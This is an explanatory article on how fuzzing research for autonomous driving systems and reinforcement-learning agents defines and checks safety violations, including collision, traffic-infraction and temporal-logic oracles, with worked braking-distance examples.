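# How fuzzing studies define safety violations in autonomous driving and reinforcement learning

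## How fuzzing tests a driving system or a learned agent

Fuzzing is automated software testing in which a program, the fuzzer, repeatedly generates or alters inputs, runs the system under test on them, and uses the results to choose the next inputs. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018) trace the word to 1990 in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, crediting Miller and colleagues, who used it for a program that fed random characters to other programs. Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft later adopted fuzzing to find security holes in their own products.

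Researchers have since applied fuzzing to the software that drives autonomous cars and to agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The input is a situation, such as a junction in the rain with a pedestrian about to cross, or two aircraft on converging courses. The output is how the system behaves over a period of time. Testers must define in advance which behaviour counts as unsafe, precisely enough for a computer to apply the definition.

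Driving on public roads is a slow way to find such behaviour. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that a driving system would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence, that it is 20% safer than an average human driver. Some dangerous encounters are also impossible to stage with real people. Most academic work therefore uses a simulator, a program that computes frame by frame how vehicles and pedestrians move and what the car's sensors would register.

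The ego vehicle is the car controlled by the software being tested. A scenario is the full set-up of one driving test: the map, the route, the weather, and the starting positions and movements of other road users. A scenario can specify ranges ("the ego vehicle drives at 10 to 20 m/s") or exact values ("15 m/s"), but a simulator can only run a scenario with exact values. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) instead calls the set-up a test case and uses "scenario" for the sequence of states that results from running it.

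### The loop

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) summarizes fuzzing as a loop. The fuzzer starts with a collection of seeds, which are ordinary, usually well-formed inputs. It picks one, mutates it, runs the system on the result and observes what happens. If the observation is interesting, the fuzzer adds the mutated input to the collection and may mutate it again later. It repeats these steps until time runs out or it reaches its goal.

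*DriveFuzz* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) presents a fuzzer for complete driving systems, built on the simulator CARLA. The fuzzer's seed is a map with a start and a goal connected by a drivable route. In each cycle, it adds one vehicle, pedestrian or invisible slippery patch to the scene, then produces a fixed number of variants by altering that addition or the weather. It loads each variant completely before the drive begins so that nothing suddenly appears in front of a moving car. During the drive, the driving system receives sensor data and returns steering, throttle and brake commands, which the simulator uses to move the car. A detector checks every frame for collisions, traffic infractions and standing still for too long.

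A misbehaviour ends the run, and the fuzzer saves the scenario with a record of the car's states. If none of the variants produces one, the fuzzer builds the next cycle on the variant with the worst driving, judged by signs such as hard braking and small gaps to other road users. The scene gets more crowded with each cycle. After a set number of cycles without a misbehaviour, the fuzzer switches to another seed.

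A fuzzer often has less to mutate when it tests a learned agent. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) alters only the state in which a run begins. Each later state has to follow from the one before it, so editing frames in the middle of a run could create sequences that no real run would contain. MDPFuzz keeps an altered starting state for further mutation if the agent then collects less reward, or if the run passes through a sequence of states unlike those already seen.

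How much feedback helps depends on what the fuzzer measures. Fuzzers for conventional software often favour inputs that make the program execute new lines of code. Kim and colleagues report that this measure saturates quickly in driving software, because its components run the same loops repeatedly on changing data. A careful drive and a reckless one may execute nearly the same code. MDPFuzz tries to measure the novelty of behaviour instead. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) repeated the MDPFuzz experiments and found that in most cases the fuzzer did better with its novelty model switched off. This result concerns only one way of measuring novelty, but it is a reason not to assume that a more sophisticated search finds more faults.

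The feedback signal guides the fuzzer's search, while a separate check determines whether a run failed. A run with violent braking and a gap of thirty centimetres scores badly, so the fuzzer mutates it further, but it counts as a failure only if the check rejects it. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish a violation that a tester has observed from a risk that the tester infers from a surrogate measure.

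A fuzzing campaign also doesn't estimate a system's failure rate. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks: finding a disturbance that makes a system fail, which they call falsification; finding the most likely failure; and estimating the probability of failure. Fuzzing is falsification, and its feedback steers the search towards failures, so finding fifty in one night of testing doesn't show how likely any of them is on a road.

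### Inside the driving system

Kim and colleagues divide a driving system into four layers. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, radar, laser scanners, satellite positioning and motion sensors. Perception combines those data to work out, for example, where the car is, what the traffic light shows and how fast a neighbouring vehicle is moving. Planning computes a route to the destination and keeps adjusting the path to follow traffic rules and avoid nearby obstacles. Actuation turns the path into steering angles and amounts of throttle or brake. As the car moves, the sensors collect new data and the cycle repeats.

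Because the layers form a loop, an error in one can cause a failure in another. Perception may misjudge the distance to an object by an amount that no test of perception alone would flag, and the planner then chooses a bad path. Actuation can also issue a plausible but incorrect command that puts the car somewhere it should not be, causing perception to fail in the next iteration. Tests of single components need fewer resources and scale better, as Zhong and colleagues note, but they miss these interactions. Fuzzers such as DriveFuzz therefore run the whole stack and check the physical state of the car, which every layer ultimately affects.

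Some systems do not separate perception from planning. In a simple lane-keeping system, one neural network may turn camera images directly into steering commands. The check on the car's motion can stay the same because it does not need access to the software's internals.

### Why a program crash is not enough

The first fuzzers counted an input as exposing a fault if it made the program under test terminate abnormally. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call this an implicit check because it relies on general knowledge (a crash is nearly always an error) and needs no specification of what the program is for. This makes it convenient for fuzzing, since it applies to almost any input. Fuzzers also use more sensitive checks. *SoK* (2024) mentions sanitizers, which expose faults such as memory errors that might otherwise go unnoticed, and differential testing,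 which compares how several programs behave on the same input.

A driving system can pass every check for software crashes and memory errors while the car drives into a wall. Suppose the planner commands too little braking. Every function returns a value, every message arrives on time, and the software is still running normally when the car hits the wall.

Developers' records contain many faults of this type. Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined 1,331 bug fixes in Apollo and Autoware, two widely used open-source driving systems. Their 20 symptom categories include crashes and hangs, but also wrong speed, poor lane position, faulty turning and stopping, mishandled traffic lights, and incorrect behaviour that does not terminate the program. An earlier study by Garcia and colleagues, summarised in *A Survey on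 Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), sorted 499 bugs from the same two projects and also found symptoms in speed control and the vehicle's trajectory. These lists show that silent faults exist, but they are a poor guide to how common such faults are, because a bug is recorded only after somebody has noticed and repaired it.

Program crashes still matter, because a car moving at speed has no driver if its driving software stops. But they are only one symptom among many, and a fuzzer that checked only for them would record a drive into a wall as a pass. Somewhat confusingly, Pang and colleagues, like many others who test reinforcement-learning agents, use "crash" for any abnormal and dangerous state, even if no program has stopped and nothing has collided.

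### The test oracle

The test oracle is the automatic check that decides whether a run passed or failed. The term goes back to work by William Howden in 1978. Barr and colleagues define a test oracle as a function that maps a sequence of stimuli and observations to true (acceptable) or false. The function may be partial, meaning it returns no answer for some runs.

To judge an oracle D they imagine a perfect one, the ground truth G, which always gives the right answer and which in practice nobody has. For a run *a*:

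- D is sound if D(a) implies G(a). Every run that it accepts really is acceptable, so no failure slips through.
- D is complete if G(a) implies D(a). It accepts every acceptable run, so it raises no false alarms.

An oracle generally cannot catch every violation and also accept all correct behaviour. One that checks only for collisions accepts a car that runs a red light at an empty junction. Rejecting all hard braking would catch more bad driving, but it would also reject an emergency stop that saved a pedestrian. The difficulty of automatically telling correct from incorrect behaviour is called the oracle problem. Generating more inputs does not solve it, because a fuzzer with a poor oracle will misjudge some of those inputs too.

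A lax oracle can miss faults without anyone noticing. Li and colleagues describe a test in which the ego vehicle meets a green light at a distance and speed that let it drive through without changing its behavior. The car passes the test, but the result doesn't show whether it detected the light, because a car that ignores traffic lights would have driven through too.

A survey from August 2026 covers 125 studies, dating from 2018 to February 2026, that applied fuzzing to AI systems of any sort. Specification-based oracles, which compare behaviour with stated rules, constraints or safety requirements, are the most common type and appear in 44 studies. Crash and exception checks appear in 26. Most of the studies test components rather than complete systems such as a car: 59 test trained models in isolation, 52 test the libraries and compilers those models depend on, and only 13 test system-level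 applications. Six studies report safety violations, while 49 report misclassification.

These counts may be low partly because the survey excluded work that generates driving scenarios without feeding the results back into the search, and because much simulator testing isn't called fuzzing. Zhong and colleagues had already collected 32 papers on scenario-based testing in simulators by 2021. The system-level category also includes applications built on language models, so fewer than 13 of its studies may concern driving or control. The annotator and checker initially agreed on how to classify only 144 of 208 candidate papers, about 69%, and settled the rest by discussion, so a difference of one or two studies in the smallest categories means little.

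### States, actions and trajectories

An oracle for a driving system or an agent has to judge a process that unfolds over time. The usual mathematical description is the Markov decision process, which consists of

- a set of states S, where the state sₜ describes the situation at time step t;
- a set of actions A, from which the agent chooses one action aₜ at each step;
- a transition function T, which gives the next state: sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ);
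- a reward function R, which gives the immediate reward: rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ).

The agent chooses actions according to its policy π, which assigns a probability π(a | sₜ) to each possible action a in the current state sₜ. A deterministic agent always takes the action its policy ranks highest, while a stochastic agent draws an action at random according to these probabilities. Pang and colleagues count the policy as a fifth component of the process. Fuzzing tests the policy, which is a neural network in most current work.

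What makes the process "Markov" is that the present state contains everything relevant to the next one:

Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, …, s₀) = Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ).

A run produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), which the oracle takes as input. Corso and colleagues express a safety requirement as a property ψ of the state trajectory and define a failure as any trajectory that does not satisfy ψ. Such a property usually concerns both the system and its surroundings. For example, "the car shall not hit a pedestrian" depends on the positions of the car and the pedestrian, so the oracle cannot evaluate it from the car's data alone.

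They also separate safety properties, which say that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which say that something good eventually happens. A single recorded collision is enough to show that a car violated the safety property "the car never collides", but no finite recording can show that it violated "the car will eventually arrive", because it might have arrived later. Testers therefore add a deadline. If the car must come within 10 feet of its goal in 100 seconds, a test run can show that it failed.

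A braking car illustrates these terms. It travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and reacts after 0.5 s. Under its policy, it then brakes at 4 m/s², although it could brake at 6 m/s². It covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m before the brakes act and 15² / (2 × 4) = 28.1 m while braking, so it stops in 35.6 m. The obstacle is 20, 30, 37 or 40 m ahead, giving four scenarios with one trajectory each.

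The action is the deceleration, and the state consists of the car's speed, the remaining distance and the time since the obstacle came into view. Without the time, the state would not determine what happens next, because a car travelling at 15 m/s could be about to brake or could have almost half a second left to wait before braking.

### Task, policy and environment

Oracles differ in what they compare a trajectory with. A task-level criterion is whether the run achieved its goal safely. For example, one test that Zhong and colleagues describe requires a driving system to cross an intersection and reach its destination without a collision. The oracle needs only the trajectory and a description of the goal, so task-level checks are easy to run. But they reveal little about why a run failed, because a car that had no chance of avoiding a collision fails in the same way as one that took no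 evasive action.

A policy-level criterion concerns whether the agent could have made better choices. Pang and colleagues build this into their definition of a bug, which counts a dangerous outcome against the policy only if the run began in a valid and solvable state, one from which an optimal policy would have stayed out of danger throughout. This test is fairer to the agent but harder for the tester, because the trajectory doesn't show what another policy would have achieved.

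An environment-level criterion covers the physical limits on a situation and the traffic rules for everyone in it. Li and colleagues give the example of a simulated vehicle that cuts across the ego vehicle's path so suddenly that the ego vehicle physically cannot brake hard enough to avoid a collision. The test then rejects the driving system, although no software could have prevented the crash. They call this a false rejection, and they argue that most methods for generating critical scenarios can produce this error because they ignore what the tested vehicle can do. The collision sensor works correctly in such a run, but the scenario is flawed, and an oracle that uses only the ego vehicle's side of the trajectory cannot detect the flaw.

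## Collisions, traffic infractions and stalled cars as failure checks

After each frame of a simulation, the fuzzer can read the position and speed of every vehicle and the colour of every traffic light, and a failure check compares these values with a rule. Some rules can be checked from a single frame. For example, the run has failed if the ego vehicle is touching a lamp post. Other rules also depend on earlier frames. A check for stalled cars has to count how long the speed has stayed at zero, because a car standing still in one frame may be waiting at a junction.

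The simplest check is whether the car hits something. The car in the earlier example travels at 15 m/s, reacts after 0.5 s and brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs 35.6 m to stop. If an obstacle is 20 m ahead, the car has 12.5 m left when it starts braking and hits the obstacle at √(15² − 2 × 4 × 12.5) = 11.2 m/s (40 km/h). It hits an obstacle 30 m ahead at 6.7 m/s (24 km/h). It stops 1.4 m short of an obstacle at 37 m and 4.4 m short of one at 40 m.

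A collision check therefore reports two failures and two passes. It does not distinguish between the two impacts, although the one at 20 m carries almost three times the energy of the other, or between gaps of 1.4 m and 4.4 m. It also does not show that the car could have braked harder.

### AV-Fuzzer and the safety potential

*AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) used a check of this kind to test version 3.5 of Baidu's Apollo on a simulated freeway and a simulated city street. The fuzzer changes only the manoeuvres of other vehicles, which can speed up, slow down, follow their lane or change lanes. The ego vehicle must keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and yield to any vehicle that has the right of way. Breaking either constraint counts as a violation only if it causes an accident. Kim and colleagues, who read the published code, report that it detects only collisions between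 vehicles, so it would miss a car driving into a fence.

Because most runs end without a collision, AV-Fuzzer also needs a graded measure of how close a run came to one. It uses the safety potential,

δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is the furthest the vehicle can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop at the hardest deceleration that is still comfortable. The fuzzer computes δ both along and across the direction of travel, and a vehicle is in a safe state if both values are positive. The fitness of a scenario is the lowest δ in the whole run. AV-Fuzzer measures it four times a second, because every measurement pauses the simulation.

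A genetic algorithm then keeps the scenarios with low values, alters their manoeuvres and swaps vehicles between them. When it finds a near miss, a local search tries close variants of that scenario. When the fitness stops improving, the search restarts from manoeuvres unlike any it has tried.

For the braking car, suppose 4 m/s² is also the comfort limit. When the brakes begin to act, d_stop is 28.1 m and d_safe is the obstacle's original distance minus the 7.5 m the car has already travelled. From then on both distances shrink at the same rate, so δ stays at its lowest value until the car stops or hits the obstacle.

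| Obstacle at | Lowest safety potential | What happens | Collision check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | −15.6 m | impact at 11.2 m/s | fail |
| 30 m | −5.6 m | impact at 6.7 m/s | fail |
| 37 m | +1.4 m | stops 1.4 m short | pass |
| 40 m | +4.4 m | stops 4.4 m short | pass |

The sign of δ agrees with the collision check here only because the car brakes exactly as hard as the formula assumes. If it braked at 6 m/s² for the obstacle at 30 m, δ would still fall to −5.6 m, but the car would stop 3.75 m short of the obstacle. AV-Fuzzer would rate that run as very promising but correctly not report it. δ must also be positive for every vehicle at the start of a run, which rules out the obstacle at 20 m, where δ is already −8.1 m before the car reacts.

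In ten hours of searching on each road, AV-Fuzzer found 13 violations, a competing method based on reinforcement learning found five, and random fuzzing found one. Li and colleagues sorted the 13 by hand into five types. In one type, a vehicle ahead of Apollo hits a stationary car and stops abruptly. Apollo began to brake 7.3 m away at 41 km/h, but it needed at least 8.75 m to stop. Even stopping in 8.75 m takes a deceleration of about 7.4 m/s², far above a comfortable level. Safety potential assumes comfortable braking, so it would have been well below −1.45 m.

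In another type of failure, a slow vehicle cut in front of Apollo at 4.56 m/s, but Apollo estimated the vehicle's speed as zero. A check should therefore use the simulator's values, because one based on Apollo's estimates would have used the same wrong speed.

A further 180 hours of searching produced 46 more violations, all variants of the same five types. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the search was saturated, which is plausible, but only for two roads, one small set of manoeuvres and one kind of failure.

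### DriveFuzz's three checks

Kim and colleagues widened the definition of failure in 2022 with DriveFuzz's checks for collisions, traffic infractions and immobility.

The collision check uses a sensor on the ego vehicle that reports contact with any object, so it covers pedestrians, buildings and fences as well as vehicles. It doesn't record who hit whom, so the run fails even if another driver rams the ego vehicle from behind while it waits at a red light. Whether such a run should fail is disputed.

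The infraction check covers speeding, lane invasion and running red lights, which according to Kim and colleagues played a direct part in about 30%, 8.5% and 4% of fatal accidents in the United States in 2018. DriveFuzz detects speeding by comparing the car's current speed with the road's limit, so a car driving at exactly the limit through thick fog passes. The lane-invasion check uses the location of the lane boundaries but not the reason the car crossed one, so a car fails even if it steers over a line to get around a vehicle blocking the road. Kim and colleagues concede that such a crossing can be harmless, so they let testers reconfigure the checks. The red-light check compares the signal's state with the car's position, so it cannot detect a car that needlessly stops at green.

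The immobility check measures how long the car has stood still, excluding legitimate stops such as those at traffic lights, and reports a failure after 60 seconds. This threshold is arbitrary, and a car that freezes in the middle of a junction for 50 seconds passes the check.

A run ends at the first violation, so its label gives the rule the car broke first. A car that drifts out of its lane and would have hit a wall two seconds later is recorded as a lane invasion. The label can therefore understate how bad the outcome would have been.

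### Testing the checks with planted errors

Kim and colleagues are unusual in having tested the checks that their fuzzer's results depend on. For each of five types of misbehaviour, they planted an error that should trigger the corresponding check and ran it in 100 scenarios. They sent a fast vehicle into the back of the ego vehicle (collision), set the target speed above the limit (speeding), switched off traffic-light detection (running red lights), disabled the control module (immobility), and forced the steering to the left (lane violation). The first four checks each caught all 100 cases. The lane check caught 96, and Kim and colleagues trace the four misses to a known problem in CARLA's lane sensor.

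Zero misses in 100 runs is good evidence that the checks catch blatant violations, although at 95% confidence the true miss rate for such violations could still be as high as about 3%. The experiment provides little evidence about borderline cases, such as a wheel that touches a line for a few frames.

The test also provides little evidence about false alarms. Kim and colleagues confirmed by hand that there were none, but every one of the 500 runs contained a planted violation, which left few opportunities for a false alarm. A fairer test would have included many careful drives with awkward but lawful manoeuvres. The 40 seed scenarios can't serve as that test, because the seed generator discarded any drive that triggered a check.

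### What the checks found

DriveFuzz found 34 bugs in a week of fuzzing: 18 in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent (a simpler driving system that comes with CARLA) and three in CARLA itself. Thirty-three were new (the exception was in Autoware), and developers had confirmed ten of the new bugs when Kim and colleagues published. To trace a failing run to a bug, the researchers replayed the recording and checked in turn whether each layer had worked correctly.

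The collision check helped find 25 of the 33 new bugs, or 76%. Kim and colleagues say this share is high because bugs in driving software usually make the car lose control. About 60% of the bugs led to traffic infractions. Some bugs count toward both percentages because one bug can cause different violations in different places. In Autoware, for instance, the target speed kept rising on certain roads regardless of the configured limit, causing speeding in some runs and collisions in others.

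Kim and colleagues argue that the lane invasion check is not redundant, even though every bug that caused a lane invasion also caused a collision in some scenario. The two checks fired in different scenarios, so using both makes the fuzzer more likely to find a bug in a limited number of runs.

Eight of the 33 bugs never led to a collision. At the bottom of a steep hill, Autoware's laser scanner registered the flat road ahead as an obstacle, and the car stopped and stayed there. Behavior Agent treated stop signs as red lights and waited for them to turn green. It also failed to slow down in advance where the speed limit dropped. A fuzzer that checked only for collisions would have missed all of these bugs. Another of the eight made Behavior Agent always stop more than 10 m short of its goal. This bug doesn't fit any of the three checks as Kim and colleagues describe them, and their table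 lists it separately as a failure to complete the mission.

Kim and colleagues calculate that AV-Fuzzer would have missed 26 of the 34 bugs. This is also 76%, but it measures something different from the other 76% in their paper. They inferred it from AV-Fuzzer's code and did not run the tool on the same systems. AV-Fuzzer's narrower check explains only some of the missed bugs, because the tool also cannot generate scenarios with pedestrians or slippery patches.

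A collision can be reported correctly but blamed on the wrong program. In one run, the car failed to follow a left-hand bend and hit a building because CARLA had not properly applied the increasing steering that Autoware commanded.

### Why a low driving quality score is not a violation

DriveFuzz computes its driving quality score only for runs that pass every failure check, so even the run with the worst score has no violation.

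The score starts at zero and subtracts points for rough driving:

score = −(ha + hb + ht + os + us + c/md)

- ha and hb count the frames with hard acceleration and hard braking, meaning at least 0.6 g, or about 5.9 m/s².
- ht counts hard turns. A frame qualifies if the steering angle is at least 20 degrees and the sideways speed divided by that angle is at least 0.18.
- os and us count oversteer, in which the rear tyres lose grip and the car turns more than the driver steers, and understeer, in which the front tyres lose grip and it turns less. DriveFuzz estimates the degree of each between 0 and 1 and counts values from 0.4 upwards.
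- md is the smallest distance to any other road user during the run, and c is an adjustable weight.

Kim and colleagues base these factors on US accident reports and the practice of car insurers. The reports attribute 52% of fatal accidents with a known cause to reckless or clumsy driving, and insurers adjust premiums for hard braking and hard turns. The 0.6 g threshold is the top of the range that US regulators have used to identify hard braking, but none of this evidence shows that hard braking is wrong in a given situation.

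The braking car shows that the score can be a poor measure of safety. Suppose the obstacle is a stopped car 37 m ahead, the simulator runs at 20 frames per second, and c is 1. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² (0.41 g), it stays below the hard-braking threshold and stops 1.4 m short of the obstacle, for a score of −1/1.4, or about −0.7. If it brakes at 6 m/s² (0.61 g), it stops after 26.25 m, leaving a gap of 10.75 m, but it brakes hard for 2.5 seconds, or 50 frames, and the score drops to −50.1. Both runs pass, but the second scores far worse even though it leaves almost eight times as much room.

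With the weight c set to 1, a 10 cm gap to a pedestrian lowers the score by ten points, as much as half a second of hard braking. A tester who wants near misses to count for more has to raise c.

A car can also commit a violation after driving that scores well. Kim and colleagues imagine an attacker who paints a false curved lane on a straight road. The car follows it across a lane boundary and onto the pavement without any harsh movement. Its driving up to that moment would earn a good score, so the score would not guide the fuzzer toward such scenarios.

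The score still works reasonably well as guidance. Kim and colleagues fuzzed Autoware for six hours with the score and six hours without it, three times each. They found an average of 19 misbehaviours with the score and 10 without. They started from a single seed scenario already known to expose a bug, and the 19 misbehaviours came from only three bugs, so the experiment mainly shows that the score helps find failing runs faster rather than find new faults.

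### AutoFuzz and SimADFuzz

Different papers use "traffic violation" to mean different things. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhong, Kaiser and Ray, 2021) presents AutoFuzz, a fuzzer that checks for two types. One is a collision with a moving or stationary object. The other is going out of road, which means driving into a lane for oncoming traffic, onto the shoulder or off the road. AutoFuzz does not count speeding, running red lights, stalled cars or crossing a solid line between two lanes that run in the same direction.

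AutoFuzz is also stricter about which collisions it counts. It ignores those in which the driving system had stopped to avoid the impact. For the three tested systems that rely on a front camera or on simple control rules, it also ignores collisions outside the front camera's view. In the planted collisions that DriveFuzz had to detect, a vehicle drives into the back of the ego vehicle, so most of them would not count for those three systems.

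A yes-or-no check gives a search no information about how close a passing run came to failing. In one of AutoFuzz's examples, the ego vehicle turns right behind another car while a pedestrian crosses the road. If the car in front moves at 3 m/s, it hides the pedestrian for too long and the ego vehicle hits the pedestrian. At 4 m/s the pedestrian comes into view early enough, and at 2 m/s the ego vehicle is slow enough to stop. A collision check records the runs at 2 and 4 m/s only as passes, although both were close to a collision.

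AutoFuzz therefore adds graded measures for each type of violation. For collisions, it measures the speed at impact, the smallest distance to other objects and how close the object was to the centre of the camera's view. For leaving the road, it measures the distances to the oncoming lane and to the road's edge, and the largest deviation from the planned route. Unlike DriveFuzz's score, the impact speed also ranks runs that have already failed. The braking car's collision at 20 m would rank above its collision at 30 m, though the check counts each as one failure.

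In one family of scenarios, with 700 simulations per system, AutoFuzz found 575 distinct violations by a learned driving system and 80 and 70 by two rule-based ones. The rule-based systems had an advantage because the simulator gave them the exact positions of other road users. After the researchers retrained the learned system on scenarios it had failed, it passed 75 to 100 of 100 other failed scenarios in each of four families. This suggests the violations contained useful information, at least about closely related situations. Companies may find the method harder to use. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) called AutoFuzz promising but said many of their scenarios are recordings of real drives, which their tools cannot yet freely alter.

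In *SimADFuzz*, Yang, Zhou and Chen (2024) returned to a list of failures much like DriveFuzz's: collisions, lane invasion, speeding, running red lights and getting stuck. The details differ. They count speeding only when the car stays above the limit for a set time, and lane invasion only for lines that cars may not cross, such as solid ones.

SimADFuzz guides its search differently from DriveFuzz, which it criticizes for reducing a whole drive to counts and a minimum distance. In SimADFuzz's example, a car brakes twice at a T-junction, first 5 m from one vehicle and then 7 m from another, but the minimum distance of 5 m reflects only the first encounter. SimADFuzz instead feeds the sequence of positions, speeds, accelerations and headings to a neural network, which estimates the probability that the scenario leads to a violation. The fuzzer combines this estimate with the minimum distance,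 the number of distinct violations so far, and a prediction from the shape of the road.

Yang and colleagues tested InterFuser, a learned driving system, for six hours with each of four fuzzers. SimADFuzz found 35 distinct violations, TM-Fuzzer 26, DriveFuzz 18 and AV-Fuzzer three. All four used the same checks, so the comparison is of their search methods. Violations counted as distinct only if they happened at different places or times, which puts AV-Fuzzer at a disadvantage because it never changes the ego vehicle's route and covered 3% of the map.

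Of the 35 violations SimADFuzz found, 20 were lane invasions, 11 were stuck cars and only four were collisions. Readers may well assume from the total that the failures were more serious. In one of the stuck cases, the car waited behind a pedestrian who stood still for too long. The car should perhaps have changed lanes, but many people would call its behaviour safe.

None of the fuzzers found any speeding or red-light violations. Yang and colleagues attribute this to InterFuser's cautious settings, which include a top speed of 5 m/s (18 km/h). A car can hardly break an urban speed limit at that speed, so the speeding check had almost no chance of being triggered.

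### Better search, and a few new checks

Since 2022, researchers have improved the search for violations much more than the basic checks that detect them. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) introduces a fuzzer that chooses mutations by learning how scenes, actions and violations influence one another. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) adds a way to forecast misbehavior to existing fuzzers, including DriveFuzz. It found 115 new collisions in 1,079 test cases for one driving system and 176 in 1,307 for another. It sorts the collisions by type, with 181 sideways and 10 frontal, but still checks for contact.

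*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, late 2026) still uses DriveFuzz's categories. It starts from failures that DriveFuzz has found and labelled as a collision, red-light violation, lane invasion or stuck car, then generates new scenarios that should fail for the same reason. Its main argument is that the label cannot establish the reason, because two collisions may come from quite different interactions. In one case, the original failure was a collision with a vehicle in the ego vehicle's path, but a language model given only the label produced a variant in which a car ran a red light.

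Some studies also look for near misses. AV-Fuzzer uses them as starting points for further search, and DriveFuzz subtracts points for them. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Gu, Koufos and colleagues (2026) list the near miss as a separate type of failure, alongside collision, lane departure, speed violation and perception fault. They run every scenario twice, once normally and once with errors in what the car perceives, and look for cases in which the errors make behaviour disproportionately worse. They describe the result as an indicator of inconsistent behaviour, not a complete oracle.

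Counting near misses as failures can greatly increase the total. On a simulated highway, the full version of one method had a near-miss rate of 44% and a collision rate of 13%. A simpler version had rates of 27% and 0.8%, or about 35 near misses for every collision. Yet the main result reported for the simpler version was only 12 failures per 100 scenarios. If that result counted every near miss, the near-miss rate must use a different denominator, so the two can't be compared directly.

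A near-miss check also needs a threshold, and distance alone is a crude measure of danger. A car that has stopped 1.4 m behind another is in less danger than one that passes a cyclist at the same distance at full speed. Some fuzzers that Yang and colleagues review instead use an estimated time to collision. In its simplest form, this is the gap divided by the closing speed. For the braking car, it falls to 0.8 s with the obstacle at 37 m and to 1.5 s with the obstacle at 40 m. A one-second threshold would reject only the 37 m run, while a two-second threshold would reject both, even though both pass the collision check.

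Most additions to the list of checks have been traffic laws. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, tested Apollo against ten Chinese and American traffic regulations. Their fuzzer provoked violations of all ten, compared with nine for an earlier fuzzer, VioHawk, and at most three for the other methods. One of the rules forbids driving onto a crosswalk while a pedestrian is crossing. DriveFuzz does not flag a car that breaks this rule if the car stays within the speed limit and its lane, runs no red light and touches no one.

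## Turning traffic law into automatic checks

To check a rule such as the one about pedestrians on crosswalks, a tester has to turn a sentence of law into a calculation on a recorded trajectory. Legislators wrote that sentence for human drivers and left part of it to common sense. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) translates most of China's road traffic regulations in this way, including the yellow-light rule, which is a useful example.

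Under Article 38 of the regulations, vehicles that have already crossed the stop line can continue when the light is yellow. The tester first chooses signals, which are quantities a computer can read at every moment of a run. Here they are the colour of the light, the distance to the stop line and the speed of the car. Next come the thresholds. Article 38 gives no speeds, distances or deadlines for yellow lights, so Sun and colleagues supplied their own. A car counts as moving above 0.5 km/h and as stopped below it. They then wrote two conditions that must hold throughout the drive. Slightly simplified, these are:

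- If the light is yellow and the car is at the stop line, the car must be moving at some point in the next two time steps.
- If the light is yellow and the line is still ahead but no more than 3.5 m away, the car must stop within three time steps.

The last step is to evaluate the conditions on a trajectory, which requires a notation with an exact meaning.

### Always, eventually and until

Sun and colleagues use signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. Its smallest statements compare a signal with a number. For example, d ≥ 2 means that the gap to the obstacle is at least 2 m. The usual connectives join such statements: "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). Three operators add time:

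- "Always", written □ or G. □(d ≥ 2) requires a gap of at least 2 m at every moment of the run.
- "Eventually", written ◇ or F. ◇[0,5](v < 0.5) requires the speed to drop below 0.5 m/s at some moment in the next five seconds.
- "Until", written U. (v < 0.5) U (road clear) requires the car to stay below 0.5 m/s until the road is clear, and the road must become clear at some point.

A formula is either true or false for a trajectory. It also has a robustness score ρ, which measures how much the trajectory satisfies (positive) or breaks (negative) the rule. The score of a comparison is its margin, so ρ(d ≥ 2) at time t is d(t) − 2. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher. "Always" takes the lowest score over the whole period, because one bad moment breaks the rule, and "eventually" takes the highest, because one good moment satisfies it.

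"Until" combines these ideas. For every moment t′ at which the waiting could end, take the score of the second statement at t′ and the lowest score of the first statement up to t′, and keep the smaller of the two. The result is the best value over all t′:

ρ(φ U ψ, t) = max over t′ ≥ t of min{ ρ(ψ, t′), min over t ≤ t″ ≤ t′ of ρ(φ, t″) }.

The braking car from the earlier examples shows what the score adds. The car stops after 35.6 m and must satisfy the rule □(d ≥ 2), which means "always keep at least 2 m from the obstacle".

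| Obstacle at | Smallest gap | Robustness score | Collision check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0 m | −2.0 | fail |
| 30 m | 0 m | −2.0 | fail |
| 37 m | 1.4 m | −0.6 | pass |
| 40 m | 4.4 m | +2.4 | pass |

With the obstacle at 37 m, the car breaks the rule without hitting anything. The score also ranks the two runs for which the collision check gives the same result. It doesn't distinguish between the two collisions, though. The gap can't shrink below zero, so an impact at 40 km/h scores the same as one at 24 km/h. A tester who wants to distinguish them has to write a second rule about impact speed.

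Deadlines can matter as much as distances. The car takes 4.25 s to stop and is still moving at 1 m/s after 4 s. The runs at 37 and 40 m therefore fail the rule ◇[0,4](v < 0.5) with a score of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, but pass ◇[0,5](v < 0.5), which allows one more second, with a score of +0.5.

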